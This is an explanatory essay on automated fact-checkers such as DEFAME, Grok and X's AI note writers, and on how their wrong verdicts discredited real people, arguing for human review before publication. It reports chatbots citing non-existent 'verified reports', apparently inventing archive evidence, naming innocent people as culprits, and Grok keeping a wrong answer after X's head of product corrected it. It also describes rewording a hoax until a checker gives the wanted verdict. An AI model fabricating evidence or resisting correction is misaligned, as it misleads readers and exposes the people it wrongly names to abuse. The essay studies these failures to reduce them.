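# Automated fact-checking: how wrong verdicts discredit people, and the case for human review

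## How automated fact-checkers work and the argument for human review

An automated fact-checker is software that gathers evidence about a statement and returns a verdict, such as true, false, misleading or not enough evidence, without a person deciding the result. Fact-checking began as a job for journalists. Organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain employ people who can spend a whole working day checking one claim and writing the article about it. Researchers spent years automating parts of that work, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, made it possible to automate all of it. Since 2025, users of the social network X have been able to get a public verdict on a stranger's post within minutes.

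Some verdicts from automated fact-checkers are wrong. When the software rates a true statement false or misleading (a false alarm), readers may think the person who made it is a liar. An obvious remedy is to have a person review the verdict before readers see it. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how the software reaches a verdict, who sees the result, and how much a reviewer could improve it.

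### One statement, step by step

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, a survey of the field by Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), gives "In 2017, global electricity demand grew by 3%" as an example of a claim that software can check fairly well, because official statistics settle it.

A person or a program must first pick out the sentence to check. Berg's post may also contain a promise and an opinion, which a search can't show to be true or false. ClaimBuster, an early system, sorts sentences into those that are non-factual, those that are factual but unimportant, and those that are factual and worth checking. Full Fact used a language model during a general election to separate numerical claims from predictions and personal beliefs. X usually has no such filter, because a user picks the post by replying to it with a question.

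*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024) is a good system for following the remaining steps, because the instructions for every stage are public. It splits the work into six stages, and a language model (GPT-4o in the main version) does the reading and writing in five of them. The system adds the model's output to a running report and gives that report back to the model at each later stage.

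1. *Plan.* The model reads the claim and proposes searches, with instructions to propose as few as possible but as many as it needs. For Berg's sentence it might propose one web search for electricity demand growth in 2017. For a post with a photograph it could also call for an image search, a reverse image search (which finds other pages carrying the same picture) or a tool that estimates the country where someone took it.
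2. *Execute.* Ordinary code runs the searches and downloads up to three pages for each. In tests it threw out pages newer than the claim, and also the sites of well-known fact-checking organisations, so that the system could not simply look up the answer.
3. *Summarize.* The model condenses each page to whatever bears on the claim. If nothing does, it prints the single word NONE.
4. *Develop.* The model reasons from the summaries to the claim. With Berg's sentence, this is where it would have to notice that a page gives the growth of all energy demand and not of electricity alone. It may use common sense but no outside facts, and it must state what information is missing.
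5. *Judge.* The model chooses a verdict from a fixed list. On one set of test claims the options were supported, refuted, misleading and not enough information, where "misleading" also covered claims that need more context. A script then extracts the chosen word from the model's text.
6. *Justify.* The model writes one paragraph explaining the verdict, with links to the main sources.

If the verdict is "not enough information", the system goes back to planning and searches again, for at most three rounds in total. It stops at the first definite verdict, whatever that verdict is. If no round produces one, the final verdict is "not enough information". The model writes the explanation last, with instructions to justify the verdict already reached. A fluent explanation with links therefore doesn't show that the verdict was checked a second time.

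One real claim in Braun and colleagues' tests was that a photograph showed the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, being dragged into a car after being shot. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step but without search, rated the claim refuted because it had no evidence for it. DEFAME found reports by CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera through web and reverse image searches. Its location tool wrongly pointed to Poland or the Czech Republic, but the model gave that little weight and correctly rated the claim supported.

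A check of this kind took about four minutes and cost 13 US cents. Researchers score a system against the reference verdict, which is the rating professionals gave the claim. DEFAME's verdict matched it on 69.7% of 300 claims that professionals had checked after GPT-4o's training data ended. Braun and colleagues concluded that the results did not yet justify real-world use and called human oversight "essential". GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is weak evidence of how a current one would score in the same pipeline.

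### Where the verdicts appear

DEFAME is a research system. The largest public use of automated verdicts is on X, where anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post, typically asking "is this true?", and get an answer in the same thread. Another chatbot, Perplexity, has offered the same service there. No person reads the answer before it appears, and anyone who opens the conversation can see it, including the person whose post is in question. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and classed 17.8% of them as requests to verify something. The median reply had only 44 views, but those viewers will often be people who are already talking to or about the speaker.

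Grok's answers also give less supporting evidence than DEFAME's reports. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers linked to or named a source. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. The median answer arrived 59 seconds after the request.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. They and two other co-authors later revised the count to 1,555,275, the figure that Wack and Warren cite. In an average month, the two chatbots received more requests than there are fact-checks in a dataset covering three decades of work by 39 professional organisations, which holds about 118,000 in English.

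People were still asking Grok for fact-checks in early 2026. Wack and Warren's sample of 47,899 requests was a tenth of those matching four common phrasings, which implies about 8,000 a day. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) put the number of users asking for a fact-check at tens of thousands a day. The figures may differ because people also use other phrasings and languages; more than half of the prompts that Bobek and colleagues collected were not in English. In the part of the sample that Wack and Warren analysed, Grok gave a plain true or false verdict 23,572 times, and 53.1% of those verdicts were "false". Scaling up to all matching requests gives roughly 125,000 public "false" verdicts in two months.

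X also runs a slower system in which people do judge the result. In Community Notes, volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. Contributors may also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent these from appearing on the post, so the public sees only notes that challenge a statement. Demand is high here too, with users filing about 5.9 million requests for notes between June 2024 and May 2025, according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026).

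Since September 2025, software accounts called AI note writers have drafted notes for the volunteers to rate. X announced the plan that July with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", which PC Gamer quoted with some scepticism. In the autumn, these accounts produced 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). By June 2026, X's own AI writer alone accounted for 41% of the notes proposed and 52% of the notes shown, according to the Community Notes team's paper on its own system, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

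X's automated note writer submits notes on a small share of candidate posts. In four weeks of June, its largest feed held 682,889 candidates. One model discarded most of them as unlikely to earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok drafted notes on the rest, other models filtered the drafts, and the writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, of which 946 ended up with a note on display. Another program deletes a draft if its early ratings are poor. Miller and colleagues trained and tuned the system to predict what raters will find helpful, which is related to finding out what is true but is a different aim.

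So human raters see an AI-written note before the general public does, but the raters can be a large audience. In October 2025 an AI note writer drafted a note saying that an MSNBC clip of a Boston protest dated from 2017. The clip was genuine and the raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post he later deleted, CJR reported. Approved notes may also soon reach more people, because X's owner, Elon Musk, said in July 2026 that the company will message users about posts that receive a note (Campbell (2026), in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

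Other software compares a new post with a store of claims that professionals have already checked and, where the two match, attaches the old verdict without investigating the new post. This is useful because, as Nakov and colleagues note, false claims keep returning, whether copied, reworded or translated, and one article can answer all of them. But readers of the new post then see a verdict that a person reached about a different post. Unless somebody checks the match, no person has confirmed that Berg's sentence makes the same claim as the one in the archive, or that the old verdict still holds. Nakov and colleagues give the example of a statement about infection rates, which can be wrong today and right next week.

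Such a matcher can abstain, meaning that it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. The note-writing bot in Poynter's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* searches for existing fact-checks and official records, and writes nothing when it finds only a check on a related topic. It is hard to say how often platforms copy verdicts automatically in 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, so there are probably fewer professional verdicts to copy there than before.

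Finally, some tools never show their verdicts to the public. A professional fact-checker enters a claim, reads the evidence and the suggested verdict, and then writes and signs the article. Fact-checkers have tended to prefer this arrangement. Full Fact interviewed people from 24 organisations for a 2020 report, and most did not expect to use software to decide verdicts in the foreseeable future. Fact-checkers depend on their readers' trust, which a wrong verdict could badly damage. Those interviews predate today's language models, and opinions may have changed since. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, describe another use, in which companies look for false claims about themselves. An employee sees the verdict rather than the public, but the company may still act on it against whoever made the statement.

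### The argument for human review

Human review means that a person with the power to change a verdict examines it, before or after it takes effect. Prior approval is the stricter form, in which the verdict has no effect until that person approves it.

1. Automated fact-checkers rate true statements false or misleading often enough to matter.
2. People believe these verdicts and act on them, and the damage outlasts any correction.
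3. Human reviewers catch a useful share of the errors.
4. The gain from catching them exceeds the cost of the delay.

Therefore, a person should review verdicts about identifiable people before those verdicts take effect.

A verdict can "take effect" when it is published, but also when a platform hides a post or an employer opens an inquiry because of it. The restriction to identifiable people exists because a wrong verdict can harm them as well as readers. If the software wrongly rejects a sentence about electricity demand, readers end up misinformed about electricity, and if the sentence appears under Anna Berg's name, they may also conclude that the minister lies.

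The premises are not four separate reasons for review, any one of which might do. They work more like factors in a product. Let *w* be the wrong-accusation share, that is, the share of all "false" verdicts that fall on true statements. Let *c* be the share of those that a reviewer would catch, and *h* the harm that one of them would do if published, counting only what a later correction could not repair. Reviewing a "false" verdict before publication then gains *w* × *c* × *h* on average, and it is worthwhile if

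*w* × *c* × *h* > *d*,

where *d* is the average cost of holding one verdict back. That cost includes the reviewer's time, the harm that false statements do while they stand unanswered, and the correct verdicts that a reviewer mistakenly blocks. With invented numbers: if one "false" verdict in ten is wrong and reviewers catch half of those, then review prevents one wrong accusation for every twenty verdicts it delays. It pays only if that one accusation would have done more harm than the twenty delays.

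The case for review fails if any of the three factors is close to zero, however large the others are. Reviewers would catch no errors if the software were accurate or if they accepted whatever it proposed, and review after publication would be good enough if corrections were quick and complete. Someone could also accept the first two premises and still prefer another remedy, such as software that abstains more often. The third and fourth premises are needed to show that the remedy should be a human reviewer who acts before the verdict is published.

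## What it means for a verdict to discredit someone wrongly

A verdict wrongly discredits someone when it is mistaken, readers can tell which person it concerns, and some of them think less of that person because of it. A false alarm is always mistaken, but whether it meets the other two conditions depends on who sees the verdict and what they do with it. Counting false alarms therefore doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

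A verdict is mistaken if it is wrong about the facts, whether or not it matches the reference verdict. Professional fact-checkers also make mistakes, and the speaker is no better off if they make the same one as the software. A verdict can discredit someone without naming them. When Grok replies under a politician's post that the photograph comes from another country, everyone in the thread knows whose post it is.

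The hardest part to establish is that the verdict caused people to think less of the person. Rumours often start before anyone asks a chatbot, and some readers already disliked the person. The best evidence is that people repeated the chatbot's answer when they made their accusation.

Many errors fail one of the conditions. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Grok told users that a real video of fires in Tehran came from a 2017 wildfire in California, and it did not change its answer after X's head of product told it to. It also said that real footage of a bombed girls' school in Minab showed Kabul in 2021. Both were serious false alarms, but RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* does not mention anyone whom readers took for a liar as a result.

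A verdict can be wrong about a recognisable person without discrediting them. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok misidentified a picture of Ahmed al Ahmed, who had wrestled a gun from one of the attackers, as a picture of an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. This error did not discredit al Ahmed, because being taken hostage does not reflect badly on a person.

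### False, unsupported, misleading, lying

Readers often confuse four judgements with one another. The table applies each of them to the sentence in which Anna Berg, the invented minister, wrote that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017.

| Judgement | What it would mean here | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| False | Demand grew by some other amount | A reliable figure that differs from Berg's |
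| Unsupported | Nobody has found good evidence for the 3% | A thorough search that turns up nothing |
| Misleading | The figure is right, but readers will draw a wrong conclusion from it, for example that 2017 was a typical year | The missing context, and a reason to think it changes what readers conclude |
| Lying | Berg believed the figure was wrong and gave it in order to deceive | Evidence of what Berg knew, such as a briefing with the right number |

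Lying is the only one of the four that concerns Berg herself. A program that searches for electricity statistics collects no evidence about what she believed. Even a correct verdict of "false" does not establish that she lied, because she may have misread a table or trusted an adviser.

An "unsupported" verdict can be correct even when the statement is true, because it describes only the evidence found so far. "Misleading" is harder to judge, since a sentence can be accurate word for word and still mislead. A "misleading" verdict on an accurate sentence is a false alarm only if the sentence would not have misled anyone in its context.

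The response to two photographs that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted on 9 June 2025 shows how quickly people move from one judgement to another. The photographs showed soldiers asleep on a crowded floor, and Newsom told President Trump that these were the troops he had sent to Los Angeles without food, water or a place to sleep. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the pictures that day, citing a source involved in the deployment. One of the first people to reply posted a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer that placed the soldiers at Kabul airport in August 2021 and cited a US military image archive. Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, reports that PolitiFact searched the archive and found no match.

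Grok was more cautious, naming Afghanistan as the likely origin of the photographs and saying that claims about Los Angeles "lack credible support", according to press coverage quoted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. Taken literally, that is a verdict of "unsupported", but it was still wrong because the Chronicle's report was credible support. When a user pointed this out, Grok said the photographs were from the US Capitol. It told another user that they were real and that the Chronicle had confirmed them, the Daily Dot reported.

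Neither chatbot had commented on Newsom's honesty, but conservative accounts accused him of deception, as Dirks reported for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. The activist Laura Loomer alleged that he had used an AI-made photo to smear Trump. Her claim did not match either chatbot's answer, so there is no good reason to blame the chatbots for it.

The woman who posted the ChatGPT screenshot soon withdrew it, writing that it was "now clear that this was not in Afghanistan!" A verdict of "false" on her post would have been correct, but she seems to have believed it, and if so she did not lie. Professional fact-checkers can also blur the distinction between a false claim and a lie. PolitiFact gave the story about old photographs its harshest rating, "Pants on Fire", a name that comes from a children's rhyme about liars.

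Newsom's case meets the definition, although the harm looks small. The users who called him a deceiver probably had little trust in him already, and a governor can easily get a reply heard.

### Speakers who were telling the truth

In the summer of 2025, Grok made several similar errors about photographs from Gaza. Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a girl pleading for food, and newspapers around the world put the picture on their front pages. Grok misidentified her as a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, found people online who relied on the chatbot and said the girl was in Iraq. RTÉ reported that some users demanded a misinformation label for the genuine picture.

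Under a post by the US senator Bernie Sanders, a user asked Grok only what year the pictures were from. Grok replied that they were taken in 2016 at a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, and added that they did not show current events in Gaza, which made the reply a verdict on the senator's post. Other users flooded the thread with it, according to the German broadcaster DW. Atkinson (2025) established in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* that the pictures were from Gaza and a few weeks old.

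The clearest case is Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament. On 3 August he posted a photograph of an emaciated girl in her mother's arms, which Omar al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP had taken in Gaza City the day before. The girl was Mariam Dawwas, aged nine, whose weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. When users asked Grok where the picture came from, it wrongly identified her as Amal Hussain, a child in Yemen in October 2018. It also credited a New York Times photographer, according to Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025). According to Orsini and Mahieddine's AFP report *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), people shared the answer widely and accused Caron of peddling disinformation.

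Disinformation usually means falsehood spread on purpose, so the accusers had used a wrong date to accuse Caron of lying. Even if the photograph had come from Yemen, Caron might have shared it in good faith.

All three conditions hold, and the link between the verdict and the accusation is unusually direct because the accusers repeated Grok's story about Yemen. Caron was publicly accused of dishonesty. He responded by calling Grok a dangerous tool for misinformation, and Orsini and Mahieddine mention no threats or lasting loss. The verdict also harmed Mariam Dawwas, the hungry girl in the picture, because readers who believed Grok no longer believed she was a child in Gaza that week.

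Grok had wrongly said that another of al-Qattaa's photographs was taken in Yemen in 2016, and users accused the newspaper Libération, which had printed it, of manipulation. An accusation like that falls on the newspaper's editors. When AFP showed the picture of Mariam Dawwas to Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that is trained partly on AFP's articles, Le Chat also wrongly answered that it was from Yemen.

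A bullet grazed the head of Arsen Ostrovsky, a lawyer, during the attack at Bondi Beach, and a selfie of his bloodied face appeared on X within hours. The picture was in effect a statement that he had been hurt. Someone asked Grok, "Does this image appear staged?" The reply reportedly began, "Yes, this image appears staged or fake". A website called The People's Voice then cited this reply in an article claiming that Israeli intelligence had arranged the attack, according to Wise (2025), in *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy*. Other people shared Grok's answer while calling Ostrovsky a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim.

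Ostrovsky first saw the fakes about himself on his way into surgery to remove bullet fragments, Wong reports in *'Millimetres from death'*. In June 2026 he told an Australian royal commission that people had said the blood was ketchup and called him a "trauma tourist", according to Ynetnews' *‘Covered in ketchup’*. The exhibits listed in the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Hearing Day 1* (2026) include a file of the abuse and hate messages he received.

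Ostrovsky's case meets the definition because people used the mistaken verdict as proof against him. It is much less certain how much of the abuse the verdict caused. Ynetnews' account of his evidence describes hostile users and manipulated images but does not mention Grok. The best-known attack on him was a different picture, made with Google's image generator, which shows a make-up artist painting blood on a smiling man who looks like Ostrovsky. One copy drew more than 41,000 likes on X, according to Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025).

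Automated tools made the opposite mistake about that picture, which was AI-generated. Grok told users that it was consistent with a real photograph. A Gizmodo reporter uploaded it to ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot for *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged*. All three called it real, and ChatGPT and Claude said it showed a film or television set. Three websites that claim to detect AI images also called it real, and one put the chance of that at 99.4%. Taouk, Workman and Hair (2025) found in *Racist and antisemitic false information spreads online following Bondi Beach terrorism attack* that a Russian disinformation site printed the picture beside a detector's result of "100 per cent human".

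Each of these verdicts was a miss, because it passed a fabricated picture as genuine, yet it supported people who were calling Ostrovsky a fraud. The first condition therefore covers any mistaken verdict, not only false alarms. The problem also reaches beyond X, since anyone can run a picture through a detector in private and publish the result.

### People who had said nothing

Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, had made no statement for anyone to check. He was at home in Toronto when a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025. An account on X posing as a local Fox station seems to have started the rumour that Mallinson was the killer, apparently because he looked like a man police had briefly detained. When users asked Grok whether the rumour was true, it named Mallinson as the alleged suspect and cited "verified reports" from CNN,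 the New York Times and Fox News. None of them had reported this, according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025).

Strangers sent Mallinson messages calling him a savage, among other names. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter on social media* (2025) reported that he went to the police and tried to remove himself from all social media. This was a sacrifice because he advocates for patients with a rare and painful form of arthritis and uses social media to reach them.

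Misidentification of this sort is a related wrong. The machine rejected a true claim that Caron had made himself, whereas it endorsed a false claim that other people were making about Mallinson, which threatened his reputation as a law-abiding man rather than his credibility. Mallinson's case fits all three conditions, although how much of the harm Grok caused is again unclear. An ordinary user's post making the same accusation had nearly 3 million views, and some of Grok's other replies called the link unconfirmed or discredited.

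Posts in June 2026 wrongly named Christi Hill and a former colleague, Tristan Parsons, as the officers in footage of Henry Nowak's arrest, which Hampshire police had released. Grok named them too. A man had stabbed Nowak, an 18-year-old student, in Southampton in December 2025 and then told police that he himself was the victim of a racist attack. Officers handcuffed Nowak as he was dying. The pictures of Hill and Parsons apparently came from old articles about their nomination for a bravery award. Hill had left the force in April 2024, and the local Police Federation, a staff association, confirmed that neither of them was involved, according to Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*.

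In an interview for Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, Hill described an "onslaught of thousands of people", some of whom wrote that she should not be alive. Police moved her out of her home for her safety. Devlin, Nguyen and Rhoden-Paul report in *Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for safety'* that she blamed Grok for part of the chaos. Grok has since posted that it named the wrong people.

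Less is public about what happened to Parsons. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that a male officer wrongly linked to the case had moved to protect himself and his family, Q Radio reported. It is unclear whether he is Parsons, because people online were naming several wrong officers. People contributed heavily to the accusations. Elon Musk asked on X when one wrongly named officer would go to prison, according to Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel, in *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’*.

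Whether the cases of Hill and Parsons meet the definition depends on what users asked Grok. If they asked whether these two people were the officers, Grok wrongly rated a statement as true, and both cases qualify. They don't qualify if users asked an open question about who the officers were, because Grok then had no statement to rate. Hill says that people were using Grok as a fact-checking tool, which suggests they asked the first kind of question, but Full Fact does not give the wording. The danger to Hill was the same either way, so it makes sense to treat misidentification as a separate wrong rather than widen the meaning of "verdict" to include it.

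A chatbot can also attribute words to someone who never said them. When Full Fact tested several chatbots, Grok wrongly answered that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". A reader who disliked the remark would have thought less of him.

These cases show a gap in the inequality for prior approval. Grok's answer about Mallinson was a "true" verdict on a false statement, so it does not count towards the wrong-accusation share, *w*, and a rule that sent only "false" verdicts to a reviewer would have let it out unreviewed. To protect people like Mallinson, a reviewer would have to see every verdict that could damage an identifiable person, whatever its rating.

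### From a fault in the software to harm

The taxonomy that Yajima and colleagues published in June 2026 traces how a software error ends up harming someone. Two of its three authors work at the Japanese company Fujitsu. The taxonomy uses a scheme from an international guide on safety standards to divide each chain of events into three stages. A *risk factor* is a weakness in the system or its inputs, such as thin training data or a bad outside source. A *hazardous situation* is a faulty output, such as a misjudgement or an explanation that does not match the evidence. *Harm* is what people then suffer, including defamation, false rumours and loss of privacy.

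They count 32 risks, 17 in normal use and 15 from deliberate attacks, and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram in which an event can occur only if at least one of the events below it has occurred. Defamation is near the top and requires a misjudgement or another faulty output, which in turn requires a risk factor.

Applied to Caron, the chain runs as follows:

1. *Risk factor.* Something led Grok to match the photograph with an older one from Yemen. Nobody outside the company knows what. The taxonomy's category for this is "misconstruction", which covers design faults, biased data and hallucination alike, so it would fit almost any error.
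2. *Hazardous situation.* Grok misjudged a picture from Gaza in 2025 as one from Yemen in 2018.
3. *Harm.* Users spread the false story, and some accused Caron of disinformation. This is defamation in the everyday sense of damage to a reputation; whether a defamation suit would succeed is a separate matter.

Between the second stage and the third, the answer had to become public and people had to believe it. The taxonomy lists blind trust in the system as a harm, at the end of the chain, although in Caron's case it was part of the cause. The taxonomy has no separate stage for publication. In the diagram of DEFAME, the harm to outsiders begins when a user decides to post the result. Grok posts its own answers on X without such a decision, and prior approval would restore one before publication.

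The part on attacks also applies to discrediting. In the paper's main example, someone who wants advertising revenue repeatedly rewords and submits a hoax until the system happens to rate it true, then shares only that result. A hostile user could do the same to get a "false" verdict on an honest speaker. This might not take many attempts, since Grok gave different users opposite answers about Newsom's photographs and about Mallinson.

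Yajima and colleagues analysed DEFAME on paper. They have not yet checked whether the risks appear in systems that people use, and they do not estimate how likely each risk is. They propose more accurate software, defences against attacks, and notices or contract terms that warn users about mistakes, but they do not propose human review of verdicts. The warnings would go to the software's users, and Caron was not one of them. A notice could have helped him only by making strangers hesitate before repeating what Grok had told them.

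## How a true statement comes to be rated false

A fact-checking program has to work out what a statement means, find evidence about the same people and events, and draw a conclusion that the evidence supports. A mistake at any step can lead it to rate a true statement false. Outsiders see only the answer from a commercial chatbot, so they often have to guess what caused the mistake. Research systems, however, record each step, and in some public cases the wording of the answer reveals the cause.

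### Misreading the statement

A fact-checking program can drop the words that show a writer is reporting someone else's claim. Suppose Anna Berg writes, accurately, "My opponent tells voters that electricity demand fell in 2017." If the program extracts only "electricity demand fell in 2017", it will correctly rate that claim false, but the verdict will appear under Berg's post.

Automated fact-checkers can also treat jokes as factual claims. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers the notes that AI note writers filed on X between September 2025 and March 2026. Some of the notes that raters rejected were accurate but irrelevant. One correctly gave the origin of a meme character under a pop-culture joke. Another correctly gave a public figure's location as a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there. The most common complaint in "not helpful"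 ratings of AI notes was that the post didn't need a note (50.6%, compared with 42.4% for human notes). One developer whose early bot wrote too many poor notes got better results after adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

An automated checker can also give too much weight to the surrounding words. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, describes a post with a clip of the MP Bansuri Swaraj reciting a Sanskrit hymn. The poster remarked that all MPs should have to recite the preamble to the constitution like that. When a user asked what Swaraj was reciting, Grok answered that it was the preamble. Anyone in the thread who had correctly called it a hymn would have seemed wrong.

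### Matching a statement to the wrong fact-check

Squash was an experimental tool that Duke University's Reporters' Lab developed from about 2017 to 2021 to show fact-checks on screen during live speeches and debates. It sent the audio to Google's speech-to-text service, used ClaimBuster to pick out factual claims, and compared these with a database of published fact-checks. When it found a match, it displayed a summary within seconds.

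Many of the matches were wrong. In the first test, President Trump mentioned the moon landings, and Squash displayed a Washington Post article on the red tape around road permits, because both texts contained the word "years". Transcription caused other errors. *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (Adair, 2021) reports that a former governor's "powerful storm that swept through Iowa" was transcribed as "Armpit sweat". Each summary stayed on screen for 15 seconds, so even when the match was good, viewers of a debate might not know which candidate the "False" referred to.

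The team's remedy was Gardener, an editing tool that let a person review the fact-checks Squash suggested before any appeared on screen. The editor chose the best one or rejected them all. The lab's two directors called the early results promising in *A lesson in automated journalism* (Nieman Lab, 2020). When the project ended a year later, Adair still thought people had to manage anything displayed.

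A current language model would probably not match a claim to a fact-check on an unrelated subject. Near misses are harder to avoid, for example when an old fact-check covers the same statistic for a different year. A wrong match will usually give the speaker a bad rating, because professional fact-checkers mostly publish unfavourable verdicts. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true".

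### Out-of-date knowledge

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so its answers may be out of date unless it searches for newer information. In autumn 2025, CJR (the Columbia Journalism Review) found an AI-written note that said an incident involving immigration officers on 9 September 2025 took place "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Another note called Trump a "private citizen", although he was in his second term. Human raters kept both notes from appearing on the posts.

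A chatbot that can search the web may still call a true statement false if it doesn't run a search. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." Two days later it searched the web and answered the same question correctly. The model is unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) attributes the error to a failure to start a search. Searches cost money and take time, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions get one. Perplexity also got the news wrong, and a spokesman said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer resources. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports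 that Claude and Google answered correctly that morning.

### Treating missing evidence as disproof

Perplexity's second mistake about Maduro was to suggest, after finding no credible reports of his capture, that claims of it "likely originate from misinformation". The lack of reports justified at most a verdict of "not enough information". Someone who had just posted the true news would have looked like a source of misinformation.

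Grok also treated a lack of confirmation as evidence of error with Gavin Newsom's photographs of sleeping troops. Its reply, which beSpacific reproduces, said that "No definitive source confirms the Los Angeles connection" and that the claims appeared to be a misattribution.

According to *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that tests the encyclopedic knowledge of language models, a naive checking model confuses evidence that doesn't mention a claim with evidence that refutes it, which increases the number of "false" verdicts. To prevent this, the project gives its checking model a rule in capital letters that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, along with three worked examples.

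Models can also abstain too rarely. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) allowed models to answer "not enough information" and counted that answer as correct when the search had failed to return the relevant fact-check. The models typically used the option for fewer than 10% of claims, and often gave a definite verdict when they should have abstained.

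Missing evidence does count against a claim when a search would have found the evidence if it existed. ChatGPT claimed that one of Newsom's photographs came from a US military archive. *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) describes how Lead Stories disproved this. Its staff checked all 78 of the archive's photographs that had the label "Afghanistan Evacuation" and the date ChatGPT had given. Neither of Newsom's pictures was there, and a reverse image search found no copy older than the San Francisco Chronicle's, so ChatGPT had apparently invented its evidence.

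### The wrong person, event or picture

A search for a name can return accurate pages about somebody else. Suppose a minister named Anna Berg truthfully says she has never been bankrupt. If a local councillor with the same name once went bankrupt, a program might rate the minister's statement false. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this "entity conflation". Each fact is correct, so checking the facts one at a time won't reveal the error.

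Automated checkers also confuse one event with another. In July 2025 a video from Jammu showed a driver hitting a man on a scooter and then coming back to hit him again. Grok misidentified it as footage of a driver ramming several vehicles a few days earlier in Bhadohi, in another part of India. It changed its answer when a journalist from Alt News posted the police statement. In another case, Grok described a video of a man stealing a manhole cover in Mumbai as a fatal road-rage attack from the year before. The theft and the attack both involved auto-rickshaws in Mumbai, which may have caused the error.

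Software checking a picture may have little to go on besides resemblance. A reverse image search finds other copies of a photograph, but a picture taken yesterday may have none, while a famous older picture of a similar scene has thousands. This may be why Grok placed Mariam Dawwas, the girl in Aymeric Caron's post, in Yemen. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology, told Orsini and Mahieddine that a chatbot would typically say such a photograph could come from almost any country with a famine. Grok eventually admitted the mistake, but the next day it again told users that the picture was from Yemen. Diesbach said this was because telling a chatbot it is wrong doesn't change its training data or the later tuning that shapes its answers.

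Software can also mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one. After a large fire near Glasgow Central Station in 2026, Grok repeatedly labelled a genuine photograph of it as AI-generated. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* confirmed the location by matching details to a nearby street and other images. Under a video of the same fire, Grok wrongly confirmed a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv.

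### Rumours that look like confirmation

Ten reports of an event may all come from one post, so they are not necessarily ten independent confirmations. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, news channels broadcast a video that supposedly showed the port of Karachi after an Indian attack. It actually showed Philadelphia after a plane crash that February. Grok answered that the video probably showed the aftermath of Indian missile strikes, in line with news reports, although it had detected a "DUNKIN" sign in the footage. Here Grok accepted a false claim, but the same reasoning would have led it to rate a true statement false if someone had said that the video came from Philadelphia.

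Accurate reports can also lead an automated fact-checker to a wrong verdict. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as real, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*. It did so because CBS News, Newsweek and CNN had reported real strikes, although their reports were not about the video.

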